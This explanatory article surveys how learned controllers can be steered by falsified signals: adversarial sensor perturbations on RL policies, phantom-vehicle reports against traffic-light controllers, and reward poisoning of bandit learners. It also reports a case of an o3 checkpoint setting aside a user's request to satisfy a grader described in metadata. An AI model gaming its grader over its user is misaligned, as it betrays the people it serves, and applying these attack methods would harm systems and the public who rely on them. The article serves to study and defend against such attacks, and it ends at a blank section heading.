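# Manipulation of learned controllers through the signals they act on

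## What is a learned controller, and which signals can it act on?

A controller is a device or program that repeatedly reads something about its surroundings and acts on the reading. A household thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a target, and switches the heating on or off, following a rule written by an engineer. In a learned controller, the rule comes from a training procedure instead. The procedure adjusts the weights of a neural network (the numbers that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs) until the network's actions score well on some measure. Learned controllers run cooling plants, play video games and, in the form of language models that work as agents, write software.

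Both kinds of controller are vulnerable to tampering, which means changing the signal a controller acts on without changing the facts that the signal is meant to report. Suppose a thermostat has a target of 20 degrees, and someone holds a candle close enough to its sensor to add three degrees to every reading. The heating now cuts out when the room reaches 17, and the room stays at about 17 for as long as the candle burns. The person with the candle has picked the room's temperature without breaking anything in the device. Anyone can work out this result in advance, but the effect of tampering with a learned controller is much harder to predict, because nobody decided what the network should do with a reading unlike those in its training.

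### From the thermostat to a trained policy

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned counterpart of the thermostat, which DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane tested on the cooling plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. Every five minutes, the system takes in 50 measurements, including temperatures, water flow rates and which machines are running. It returns 12 values. Some are on/off commands, and the rest are setpoints, the targets that the plant's own lower-level controllers try to reach. The system used about 9 percent less energy than Trane's hand-written rules at one site and about 13 percent less at the other.

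Reinforcement learning, the family of training methods behind it, has a standard vocabulary. The *state* is the situation the controller is in, an *observation* is what it receives about that situation, and an *action* is what it does next. The *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule for choosing an action from the observations received so far. The *reward* is a number that scores each step. In the cooling plants, it is the negative of the energy used in those five minutes, so using less energy gives a higher reward.

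In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) distinguishes the state of the world $w_t$, the observation $o_t$ it produces, and the internal state $z_t$ that the controller builds from its observations and uses to pick the action, $a_t = \pi(z_t)$. Textbooks often use one symbol for all three, assuming that the observation reveals everything that matters. Luo and colleagues also use "state" and "observation" interchangeably, but note that their plant does not strictly meet this assumption. The distinction matters for tampering because the attacker changes $o_t$ and leaves $w_t$ alone.

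Training aims at a high total of rewards over time, called the *return*:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight future rewards get. With five-minute steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward an hour away keeps about 89 percent of its value, and a reward a day away keeps less than 6 percent. Luo and colleagues instead set $\gamma$ to 1 and added up energy over a fixed period, partly because facility managers find a fixed period easier to understand.

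Most controllers are used with *frozen weights*, meaning that training has stopped and the network only chooses actions. *Two Notions of a Goal* (2025) contrasts such systems with continual learners such as humans, who learn and act at the same time. The cooling system falls between the two because its operators retrained it every day on all the data collected so far. A controller with frozen weights can still behave differently when its inputs change, just as the thermostat follows the same rule all year but acts differently in January and July.

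### Two jobs for one word

Reward can do two quite different jobs in a system like this. Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, sets out the usual one step by step. The network acts through a batch of episodes. A reward function then scores what happened. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps, makes the high-scoring actions likelier and the low-scoring ones rarer, and the cycle starts again. In REINFORCE, about the simplest algorithm of this kind, the adjustment is

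$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, G \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\eta$ for a small step size and $G$ for the return. The return settles how far the weights move and in which direction. It is not among the inputs to $\pi_\theta$. An engineer could delete the reward function once training is over, and the controller would carry on exactly as before. Ringer's comparison is with someone who breeds only from the dogs that sit on command: after enough generations the dogs sit, though no dog ever got a biscuit.

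Designers can also feed the previous step's reward to the controller as a reading, so that the policy becomes $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, r_{t-1})$. The *observed reward* is the reward value the controller reads while running. The *true reward* is what the designers' measure would give for what actually happened. The two normally agree during training, but they differ once somebody alters the reward input.

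For example, if a cooling plant's energy meter is used only to compute reward, a false reading doesn't affect the setpoints the controller picks this afternoon. It enters tonight's retraining and distorts the network that picks tomorrow's setpoints. If the reading were also an input to the policy, it could change this afternoon's setpoints too.

A system trained by reinforcement learning need not be trying to maximise reward. Mikulik (2019), in *Utility ≠ Reward*, imagines a network trained to reach the exits of mazes in which the exit door is always red. Its weights are then frozen, and it is placed in new mazes with blue exits and scattered red objects. It might find the blue doors, blunder into walls, or go quickly and competently to the red objects. Training rewarded reaching the exit in all three cases, so the network's goal must depend on its weights and cannot be inferred from the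 reward.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) defines a reward optimizer as a system that reliably chooses reward without the finished task over the finished task without reward. It argues that selecting for high reward does not by itself produce such a system. If the goal is the only red object in training, selecting for reward selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success but produced humans, most of whom do not pursue reproduction as such.

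This shows that reward-maximising does not follow from the training method, but whether it happens anyway is less certain. Turner's essay covers policy-gradient methods, the group REINFORCE belongs to. The discussion in *When is reward ever the optimization target?* starts from a rebuttal by the writer gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The cooling controller gives this view some support, since its program explicitly looks for the action with the lowest predicted energy use, and energy use is its reward. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner rates direct reward optimisation as somewhat more likely than Turner did in 2022, partly because language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen reasoning about it. Turner still expects that direct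 reward optimisation will not arise spontaneously.

Some of the confusion comes from the term "RL agent", which can mean either a system trained by reinforcement learning or a system that aims at reward. A reader pointed this out in the comments on Hubinger (2019), *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, and suggested "RL-trained agent" for the first meaning and "reward-maximizer" for the second. Hubinger agreed that "reward-maximizer" was a much better term for the second.

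### Three signals that someone can falsify

Mikulik's further claim that a policy cannot pursue something to which it has no direct access is too strong. A controller may read its reward while running, or it may have learned from text or experience a good idea of what earns reward. It can therefore be misled in more ways than the candle example illustrates.

*Readings of the world*, such as temperatures, camera images or the position of a ball on a screen, are the plainest signal. A false reading makes the controller respond as usual to a situation that does not exist. Safety checks may not help if they depend on the same readings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how the cooling controller hands control back to the plant's ordinary rules when no available action is safe, but the controller uses its sensor readings to predict which actions are safe.

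*Observed rewards* matter most when the controller has to learn during use which behaviour earns reward. For example, if a machine has two levers and the better one changes from session to session, a fixed preference stored in the weights cannot do well. The controller has to try both levers, observe the rewards and settle on one. It can do this with frozen weights if the network keeps a memory of earlier rewards, which researchers call in-context reinforcement learning. Someone who swaps the displayed rewards falsifies the controller's information about how well it is doing, but not about the levers' shape or position.

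*Information about what a grader rewards* concerns the standard of success. A grader is the process that scores a model's output, often another program. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term reward-seeking for the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked for an odd number, but metadata in the same text described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model, a checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 from late in a training run without safety training, set aside the request to satisfy the grader. The researchers chose this transcript because it is striking, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens. It does show that a text description of what would earn a reward can act as a signal even when no reward is shown.

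### Selection and control

Knowing which signals a controller reads does not tell us how it turns them into actions. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) distinguishes two processes that people call optimisation. Its example of selection is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly generates and scores candidate solutions, then outputs a good one. The algorithm can try any candidate, bad candidates only use up computing time, and only the final output matters. Its example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which has sensors and steering but only one flight. The missile cannot try other routes to see how they would end, and each correction changes which corrections are possible later.

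The two are often nested. A chess program plays one game, in which each move counts, and picks its moves by comparing many possibilities. The cooling controller works the same way. At each step it samples 100,000 permitted actions, drops those it predicts will break a comfort or safety limit, and usually picks from the rest the one with the best predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. Engineers wrote the loop that compares these actions, and the network only supplies the scores. Whether training can produce such a loop inside a network without anyone putting it there is a separate question. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) coined the word "mesa-optimization" for this possibility.

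Demski does not claim a sharp line between selection and control, and tries several definitions that each fail in some case. Selection can't be defined by perfect feedback, because a thermostat with a flawless thermometer is still a controller, or by happening offline, before anything counts, because natural selection happens live. Wentworth (2021), in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, instead proposes distinguishing searches by whether they run on the world or on a model of it. To find the heaviest rock in a pile, one can compare rocks two at a time on a balance, or weigh them all once and search the spreadsheet, possibly using the same procedure. Some readers replied that a spreadsheet is a physical thing too, which is true, but the distinction still matters here because a model can be wrong while the world stays as it was. A controller that searches a model built from falsified readings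 will find the best plan for the wrong world, and may carry out that plan very well.

An observer can judge control by what a system brings about, but good performance alone does not prove selection, because selection happens inside the system.

### Where the three questions come from

Three questions about any learned controller come from Hubinger's list of proposed experiments. The first is whether someone who alters the controller's signal can steer it. The second is whether its behaviour can be written as the pursuit of a reward. The third is whether it searches internally for ways to satisfy a *proxy*, a feature that accompanied the true reward in training and that the controller pursues instead. Hubinger called the list "mostly just a brain dump" and offered the experiments to anyone who wanted to carry them out.

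To test steering, Hubinger proposed training a network that sees its previous reward, altering that observed reward at test time, and measuring whether the network keeps to the original reward or switches to the new one. The question about rewards comes from a proposal to let a language model act in an environment and apply inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that the model's behaviour would serve well. The experimenter would then check whether the inferred objective is coherent and compare it with that of a network trained directly on the reward. For proxies, Hubinger suggested training a network where several simple objectives explain the reward equally well, then testing it where those objectives diverge, as in Mikulik's mazes. This last experiment can expose a proxy but cannot show that the network searches for ways to satisfy it, since a fixed habit of heading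 for red things would produce the same result.

The answers can come in any combination. Suppose a trained thermostat has only two weights, $k = 1$ and $b = 20$, and switches the heating on whenever $b - k\,o > 0$, where $o$ is the sensor reading. Whoever controls the sensor can set the room's temperature to the degree, just as with the candle. An observer can also describe the thermostat as pursuing a reward, for instance one that falls as the reading moves away from 20. A reward based on the room's real temperature would fit equally well until the sensor went wrong. The device does one multiplication, one subtraction and one comparison with zero. It generates no candidate actions and compares no plans, so it does no search, even though it is completely steerable through its sensor. A chess program with frozen weights and no reward among its inputs is the reverse case. It searches at every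 move, but a falsified reward would not change how it plays.

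## How much harm can false sensor readings do?

A small change in a neural network's inputs may have no effect on its action or may reverse it, so researchers mostly study the worst case. They set a limit on how far an attacker can alter the readings, then calculate or measure how much reward the controller can lose.

### The state-adversarial decision process

The standard model comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. It extends the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of a control problem, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$. The extended version adds an attacker, and each step runs as follows:

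1. The world is in a state $s$, which the attacker sees.
2. The attacker picks a false state $\hat s$ from a permitted set $B(s)$.
3. The controller reads $\hat s$ and draws its action from $\pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)$.
4. The world responds to that action from its real state $s$, which also determines the true reward.

For the thermostat and its candle, $B(s)$ would contain every temperature from the true one to three degrees above it. In most experiments, $B(s)$ contains all readings in which no component is off by more than a budget $\epsilon$. The results hold only for attackers whose false readings stay within $B(s)$.

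For a fixed policy, the value of a state under the strongest such attacker satisfies

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big]$$

The bracket holds the reward for one step plus the discounted value of the next state. The two sums average it over the actions the controller might take and the states that might follow. The minimum selects the false reading $\hat s$ that makes this average lowest. $\hat s$ appears only inside $\pi$, while the transition and the reward use the real state $s$. Applying the right-hand side repeatedly to any initial guess for $\tilde V$ converges to the solution, because each round multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$.

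Choosing harmful false readings is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem for the attacker. Its actions are the false readings, its reward is the negative of the controller's, and the controller is part of its environment. It can therefore learn by trial and error, without access to the controller's weights. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained such an attacker against two simulated running robots. An earlier strong attack had brought the robots almost to a standstill, with less than a tenth of their usual reward. The learned attacker made them run backwards, which earned them a large negative reward. It needed to see the true state and to practise on the controller, which not every real attacker could do.

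McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, generalised this to attackers who can also alter states, actions or rewards, and showed that such attackers can plan an optimal attack in polynomial time. They describe the defence as a Stackelberg game, in which the designer commits to a policy and the attacker then responds. Defending is harder than attacking because, even against an attacker who never changes tactics, the controller must act without knowing the true state.

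### When the best policy earns nothing

Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper includes a small example with three states and two actions:

| True state | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $S_1$ | stay, reward 0 | go to $S_2$, reward 1 |
| $S_2$ | stay, reward 1 | go to $S_3$, reward 0 |
| $S_3$ | stay, reward 1 | go to $S_1$, reward 0 |

With accurate readings, the best policy takes action 2 in $S_1$ and action 1 in the other two states. It receives a reward of 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

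Now suppose the attacker can report any state in place of any other. In $S_1$, the attacker reports $S_2$, so the controller takes action 1, stays where it is and earns nothing. In $S_2$ and $S_3$, the attacker reports $S_1$, so the controller takes action 2, moves on and again earns nothing. The policy that was optimal now earns 0 from every starting state. A policy that picks its action by tossing a coin earns a reward half the time, for a total of 50, whatever the attacker reports.

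The coin toss isn't optimal either, and no other policy is. "Always take action 1" earns 100 from $S_2$ and $S_3$, so an optimal policy would have to earn 100 from both. But when the true state is $S_2$, the attacker can report any state, so the policy would have to take action 1 with certainty whatever state is reported. The only such policy is "always take action 1", which earns 0 from $S_1$, where the coin toss earns 50.

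This result rules out only a policy that is best from every starting state at once. A designer who knows how often each start occurs can still look for the policy with the best average. The result also applies only to policies without memory. If the controller has a record of its starting state, $S_1$, and of its own actions, it can take action 2 once and action 1 forever after, and collect the full 100 without using any readings.

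Memory is less decisive in larger problems, where the world is partly random and the controller needs some information from its sensors, but it still seems to help. In 2021 experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that networks with a memory of past readings could withstand attacks better than networks without one. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) presents the first algorithm for finding approximate equilibria between an attacker and a controller with memory. In such an equilibrium, neither side can gain more than a little by changing its strategy.

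### A bound that is often too loose

How much a given policy can lose depends on how strongly its actions react to the readings. Zhang and colleagues proved that

$$\max_s \big\{V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_\pi(s)\big\} \;\le\; \alpha \, \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)$$

$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] \max |R|$$

The left side is the largest loss of value from any starting state. $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of action probabilities. It is 0 when the true and false readings lead to the same probabilities and 1 when they lead to entirely different actions.

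If a policy's actions do not depend on a reading, the distance is 0 and an attacker cannot harm the policy through that reading. This is true of the coin toss and of heating on a timer, which the candle does not affect. But the bound only compares how the same policy performs with true and false readings, so the timer may still heat the house badly without any attack.

For policies that do use their readings, the bound quickly stops being informative. At $\gamma = 0.99$, $\alpha$ is about 19,800 times the largest reward, but a policy cannot lose more than 200 times the largest reward, the gap between earning the best reward forever and the worst one forever. The bound reaches that limit at a distance of about 0.01, so it no longer rules out total failure once a false reading shifts about one percentage point of probability from one action to another. The threshold is a more useful 0.11 at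 $\gamma = 0.9$, but only 0.001 at $\gamma = 0.999$. The theorem does not apply to the cooling controller described earlier, because its designers set $\gamma$ to 1.

Many controllers always take the action with the highest score. For them, the distance at any reading is either 0 or 1, so at realistic values of $\gamma$ the bound gives a guarantee only if no permitted false reading ever changes an action.

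### Training controllers to react less

Even a loose bound can suggest what to train for. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty to the usual training objective, so that the network minimises

$$-\,\text{return} \;+\; \kappa \sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)$$

Here $D$ measures how much the action changes, and $\kappa$ sets the weight of the penalty. For each state visited in training, the procedure looks for the permitted false reading that would change the action most, then adjusts the network's weights to reduce that change. It cannot try every false reading, so it either searches with noisy gradient steps or computes an upper limit on how much the network's output could change.

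In plain adversarial training, the more obvious method, designers attack the controller while it trains and leave the learning algorithm to adapt. This had worked for image classifiers but did badly here. The table gives rewards for three simulated walking robots, without an attack and under the most damaging of five attacks, some of which used the network's weights. "Adversarial" means that the designers attacked the controller during half the training steps, and "penalty" is the version that searches with noisy gradients.

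| Robot | Ordinary training | Adversarial | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3168 → 734 | 174 → 42 | 3523 → 1403 |
| Walker2d | 4620 → 914 | −11 → −12 | 4912 → 2468 |
| Humanoid | 5271 → 884 | 234 → 98 | 6624 → 6074 |

The adversarially trained robots could barely walk even without an attack. The penalty helped all three, though Hopper still lost more than half its reward.

One problem was that attacks during training could stop the controller from learning the task. Zhang and colleagues (2021) add that the early training attacks were too weak to prepare a controller for stronger ones. In Atari games, the main weakness is probably in how the network processes the image, which the penalty addresses directly. Zhang and colleagues trained an attacker and the controller in alternation, so that the attacks improved along with the defence.

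The image-processing weakness can be extreme. In the video game Pong, an attacker with the network's weights lowered an ordinary controller's score from a perfect 21 to the worst possible, −21, by changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range. A controller trained with the penalty still scored 21, and the researchers could prove that no attack within that limit would have changed any of its actions in the test games. In another game, RoadRunner, they could prove this for only 47.5 percent of actions.

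Making the network smoother does not remove every vulnerability. The 2021 paper also tests a small grid world in which the controller is a lookup table rather than a network. An attacker who could only shift the reported position by one cell still drove the controller into a trap repeatedly. The weakness was in the policy itself, which took routes where one wrong step could do serious harm.

### Assuming the worst at every step

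Another defence leaves the reading uncertain and plans for that. The controller keeps a set $M$ of all true states consistent with its past readings and actions. It then chooses

$$a = \arg\max_{a} \min_{m \in M} Q(m, a)$$

where $Q(m,a)$ is the learned value of taking action $a$ in state $m$. In other words, it takes the action whose worst outcome over the possible states is least bad.

This method usually applies the same pessimism during training, so its benefit could come from the training or from the rule for choosing actions. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, separated the two by keeping each controller's learned values and changing only the rule. On a five-by-five grid with pessimistically trained values, the worst-case rule had a better worst result than the ordinary rule in 448 of 500 runs.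 Pessimistic training added a smaller gain. A designer therefore can't save computation by doing the worst-case reasoning only during training.

The rule also hurts performance when there is no attacker. On this grid, a controller gains 10 points for reaching the gold, loses 10 for hitting the bomb and loses 1 for every step. With true readings, an ordinary controller averaged 7.35. The pessimistic one averaged −687, because it usually could not narrow its position down to fewer than three or four cells. Some of those cells were often next to the bomb, and in about 70 percent of episodes the controller ran to the 1,000-step limit without reaching the gold.

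That is an unusually harsh test, since an error of one cell is large on a map five cells wide. On a continuous version of the grid with a smaller error, the pessimistic controller averaged 3.7 with accurate readings, against 4.1 for the ordinary one. Under an attack that searched for the most damaging reading, the pessimistic controller scored 2.0 and the ordinary one scored −20.8. However, the pessimistic controller had an exact model of how its environment changes, which few real controllers have.

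The same experiments illustrate how easily a weak test can make a defence look better than it is. The pessimistic controller on the small grid averaged −159 against attackers who saw only the true state. Its average fell to −435 when the attackers could also see which states it still treated as possible.

These defences also offer no guarantee against an attacker who goes outside the permitted set. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the best defences based on diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators, can cope with bounded attacks even when the budget is large. Attacks that change the content of a scene need not stay within any such budget, and Venkatesh and colleagues explicitly exclude them.

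### Attacks that force a chosen behaviour

The attackers described so far only want the controller to fail, but one might instead want it to do something specific, such as slow a self-driving car at one crossing to cause a traffic jam. The car's reward might hardly change, so a defence that protects the reward could miss the attack.

Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma tested this on simulated robot arms in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (2024, published at ICLR 2026). Each arm had learned one task, such as opening a window, and the attacker tried to make it do the opposite. The attacker had 20 recorded episodes of the behaviour it wanted, though four worked nearly as well. A second network learned to distinguish those recordings from the attacked arm's behaviour, and the attacker earned reward for making the two hard to tell apart. The attacker could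 shift each component of the sensor reading by up to 0.3 standard deviations.

In the "black-box" version of the attack, the attacker saw the arm's readings and actions, and in the "no-box" version only the readings. Neither version gave the attacker the weights of the arm's controller. Under attack, an arm trained to open a window closed it almost as well as an arm trained to close it. It scored 3,962 on the closing task with black-box access and 4,036 with no-box access, compared with about 4,540 for the arm trained to close the window. Random noise of the same size gave a score of 947.

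An attacker with the full weights and a copy of the desired policy scored only 1,666 when it optimised each false reading separately, so planning ahead helped more than knowing the network. The attack was much less effective on some tasks. Forcing an arm to open the window scored only about 560 out of a possible 4,508, probably because opening and closing required such different movements. Such attacks are also reportedly less effective on controllers that read images.

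Adversarial training made little difference in most of these tasks. On the window-closing task, the strongest attack scored 4,505 against an undefended arm, and 4,270 and 4,041 against arms trained with two versions of adversarial training. Penalising changes in action reduced the score to 485. This fits the theory, since an arm that barely reacts to false readings is hard to steer towards any goal, whereas adversarial training prepares it for one kind of attack. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) likewise found that adversarial training helped against random noise but not against attacks guided by a safety constraint inferred from demonstrations.

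The penalty can also make a controller worse at its own job. Yamabe and colleagues proved a bound in which early steps count for more, so they weakened the penalty as an episode went on. This improved the arms' performance on their own tasks by 28 percent on average and protected them about as well as the constant penalty in nearly every case. In the exception, the attacker's goal was to close a drawer, and the attack scored 4,860 against the new method, slightly more than with no defence. The constant penalty held that score to 4 but cut the arm's reward on its own task roughly in half.

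### False reports to traffic lights

Tests on simulated robot arms don't show who could alter the readings in practice. Traffic lights are a more concrete case, because some designs count vehicles by the radio messages the vehicles send.

Qu, Tang and Ma (2021), in *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, simulated 493 vehicles on the road network of Monaco, with learned controllers at 30 junctions. Thirty of the vehicles colluded, and each could pose as up to ten vehicles. The colluding vehicles did not know the controllers' policies, but they could see the time, their location and the traffic at the next junction. They learned what to report over about 3,000 simulated episodes. A peer-reviewed version of the paper appeared in *ACM Transactions on Intelligent Systems and Technology* in 2023.

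In the 2021 results, the colluders' average wait fell from 15.3 seconds to 1.2. Everyone else's rose by about 62 percent, from 25.3 to 40.9 seconds, although this figure varied a lot between runs. The researchers suggest updating the controllers often, since a group might need a year or more of real traffic to learn the attack. This is less reassuring because, in their baseline, colluders who claimed to be ten vehicles every time, with no learning, waited only 2.0 seconds.

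Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, found the same thing with a single attacker. In their simulation of a real junction in Cologne, the attacker could add phantom vehicles to the two lanes of one approach, but could not remove real vehicles or alter reports from the other approaches. The table shows the average wait across the network when the attacker could add up to ten vehicles per lane.

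| Attacker | Access | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.3 s |
| Adds a random number | None | 9.8 s |
| Always adds the maximum | None | 17.5 s |
| Trains an imitation of the controller | Own approach's traffic, current light phase | 15.4 s |
| Trains a better imitation | All approaches' traffic, current light phase | 16.7 s |
| Uses the controller itself | Full weights | 17.0 s |
| Uses the controller itself and can alter any reading | Full weights, all reports | 56.4 s |

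The last two rows come from a separate comparison, in which the attacker with the limited imitation reached 16.4 seconds. Knowing more about the controller hardly mattered, since an attacker who can only add phantom vehicles has an obvious strategy of reporting a longer queue. The damage grew sharply only when the attacker could change more of the readings.

The imitation attack raised the wait on the other three approaches from 3.2 seconds to 14.8, while the wait on the attacker's own approach fell from 2.2 seconds to 1.7. The controller responded as it had learned to respond to a long queue, and the attacker's approach went from 46 to 66 percent of green time. Five separately trained controllers were all vulnerable, with waits of 10 to 13 seconds under attack, so the main controller was one of the more susceptible.

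Both traffic studies ran entirely in simulation, and neither tested a defence. Saleh and colleagues propose checking reports for plausibility, for example by limiting how fast a queue can grow, but an attacker could stay within that limit by adding phantom vehicles gradually.

A fixed timetable, which uses no sensor readings and so cannot be affected by false ones, gave an average wait of 38.9 seconds at the same junction. The imitation attack, with up to 20 phantom vehicles per lane, raised the learned controller's average wait to 27.2 seconds. This removed about two thirds of its advantage over the timetable, but the wait was still shorter. The learned controller did worse than the timetable only when the attacker could alter every reading.

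## What happens when the controller reads false rewards while it runs?

False rewards can affect a running controller only if it reads them, and most of the controllers described so far do not. Others need to read the reward because no other input indicates which action is currently the good one.

### When reading rewards pays

Suppose a network has ten pulls to divide between two levers, A and B. In each session, one lever gives a reward of 1 on every pull and the other gives 0. The rewarding lever is A with probability $1-p$, where $p$ is at most one half, and the network can learn which lever it is only from the rewards. The table compares a policy that always pulls A with one that starts on A and switches levers whenever it reads a reward of 0.

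| Policy | A pays | B pays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull A | 10 | 0 | $10(1-p)$ |
| Change lever after a zero | 10 | 9 | $10-p$ |
| Change lever after a zero, rewards inverted | 1 | 0 | $1-p$ |

With true rewards, the policy that reads them loses at most one pull and earns $9p$ more on average. At $p = 0.5$ the advantage is 4.5 points per session, so training selects strongly for networks that read rewards. At $p = 0.01$ it is 0.09 points, which the randomness of training could easily hide. At $p = 0$ there is no advantage, so training no longer favours a network that uses its reward input.

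If someone inverts the display, the controller reads 0 for every 1 and 1 for every 0. If A gives the reward, the controller earns a point on its first pull, reads a 0, moves to B and stays there. If B gives the reward, the controller reads a 1 on A and keeps pulling A. Its average total falls to $1-p$, while the policy that always pulls A still earns $10(1-p)$.

If someone inverts the display in a fraction $q$ of sessions, the reward-reading policy averages $10 - p - 9q$. This beats the fixed policy only when $q$ is less than $p$, meaning that B is the rewarded lever more often than someone inverts the display.

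An attacker who chooses every displayed reward can also choose which lever the controller pulls. Showing a 0 for each pull of A and a 1 for each pull of B moves this controller to B after one pull and keeps it there. If A is the lever that gives rewards, the attacker has to show a false reward on all ten pulls. An attacker needs surprisingly few false rewards against learners that average their rewards over many pulls.

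### Bandits and regret

The levers are a small case of the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem named after the slot machine. A learner faces $K$ arms and pulls one in each of $T$ rounds. Pulling arm $i$ gives a random reward whose mean, $\mu_i$, the learner does not know. News sites use bandit algorithms to decide which article to show, and treat a click as the reward.

The usual measure of performance is *regret*, the reward lost by not having chosen the best arm throughout:

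$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\mu^{*} - \mu_{I_t}\big)$$

Here $\mu^{*}$ is the highest mean reward and $I_t$ is the arm pulled in round $t$. If the best arm's mean reward is 0.4 higher than another's, a learner that keeps pulling the worse arm has a regret of $0.4\,T$. Good algorithms pull bad arms less and less often, so their regret grows only like $\log T$.

Two simple algorithms achieve this. Epsilon-greedy usually pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far, but sometimes picks an arm at random, and does so less often as time passes. UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", pulls the arm with the highest value of

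$$\hat\mu_i + 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_i}}$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the arm's average observed reward, $N_i$ is the number of times the learner has pulled it, and $\sigma$ is the noise level of the rewards. The second term is a bonus for arms that the learner has rarely tried.

### Control at logarithmic cost

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who intercepts the learner's rewards. In each round the attacker sees the chosen arm and its true reward, then subtracts some amount $\alpha_t$, possibly zero, before the learner reads the reward. The attacker wants to make the learner pull a particular inferior target arm in nearly every round, and to keep the total alteration $\sum_t |\alpha_t|$ small. Large recommendation systems may be vulnerable to this attack because they choose articles, collect clicks and update the policy in separate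 places.

Suppose the attacker knows the mean rewards, and let $\Delta_i$ be the amount by which arm $i$'s true mean reward exceeds the target's. The attacker lowers every reward from a better arm $i$ by $\Delta_i + \varepsilon$. The target's observed mean reward is then $\varepsilon$ higher than that of each of these arms, so each pull of one of them adds $\varepsilon$ to the learner's regret, measured on the observed rewards. If that regret is at most $C \log T$, the learner can make at most $(C/\varepsilon)\log T$ such pulls. The attacker alters rewards only in these rounds, so the total alteration is also at most proportional to $\log T$.

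Raising the target's rewards instead would mislead the learner just as well, but it would take far more tampering, since a successful attacker would have to alter the reward in almost every round.

Real attackers rarely know the means, so Jun and colleagues proved similar results for one who works only from the rewards seen so far. Against UCB, this attacker lowers the reward of a non-target arm just enough to put the arm's average below the target's by a margin that includes a chosen constant $\Delta_0$. UCB will then pull the arm again only if its bonus can close the gap, which requires

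$$3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_i}} \ge \Delta_0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad N_i \le \frac{9\sigma^2}{\Delta_0^2}\log t$$

Allowing for two early pulls, the theorem says that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner pulls each non-target arm at most $N = 2 + (9\sigma^2/\Delta_0^2)\log T$ times. With only two arms, the total alteration is at most

$$N(\Delta + \Delta_0) + \sigma\sqrt{32\,N \log\frac{2\pi^2 N^2}{3\delta}}$$

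For a true gap of $\Delta = 0.4$, with $\sigma = \Delta_0 = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and a million rounds, the bound on non-target pulls is $N = 2 + 9 \times 13.8$, or about 126, and the attacker subtracts at most about $63 + 24 = 87$ in total reward. The learner spends at least 999,874 rounds on the worse arm and loses about 400,000 in true reward, more than 4,000 times the amount subtracted. A run a thousand times longer would increase $N$ by only about 62.

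Simulations with two arms gave similar results. Epsilon-greedy pulled the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without an attack. UCB pulled it in all but two of ten million rounds under attack and in 156 without an attack.

The theorem unrealistically lets the attacker change a single reward by any amount. The attack on UCB relies on this, subtracting so much from the better arm's rewards near the start that the arm looks terrible for a long time afterwards. On a news site where each reward is a click or no click, for example, nobody could report a reward of −3.

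### Better learners are easier to steer

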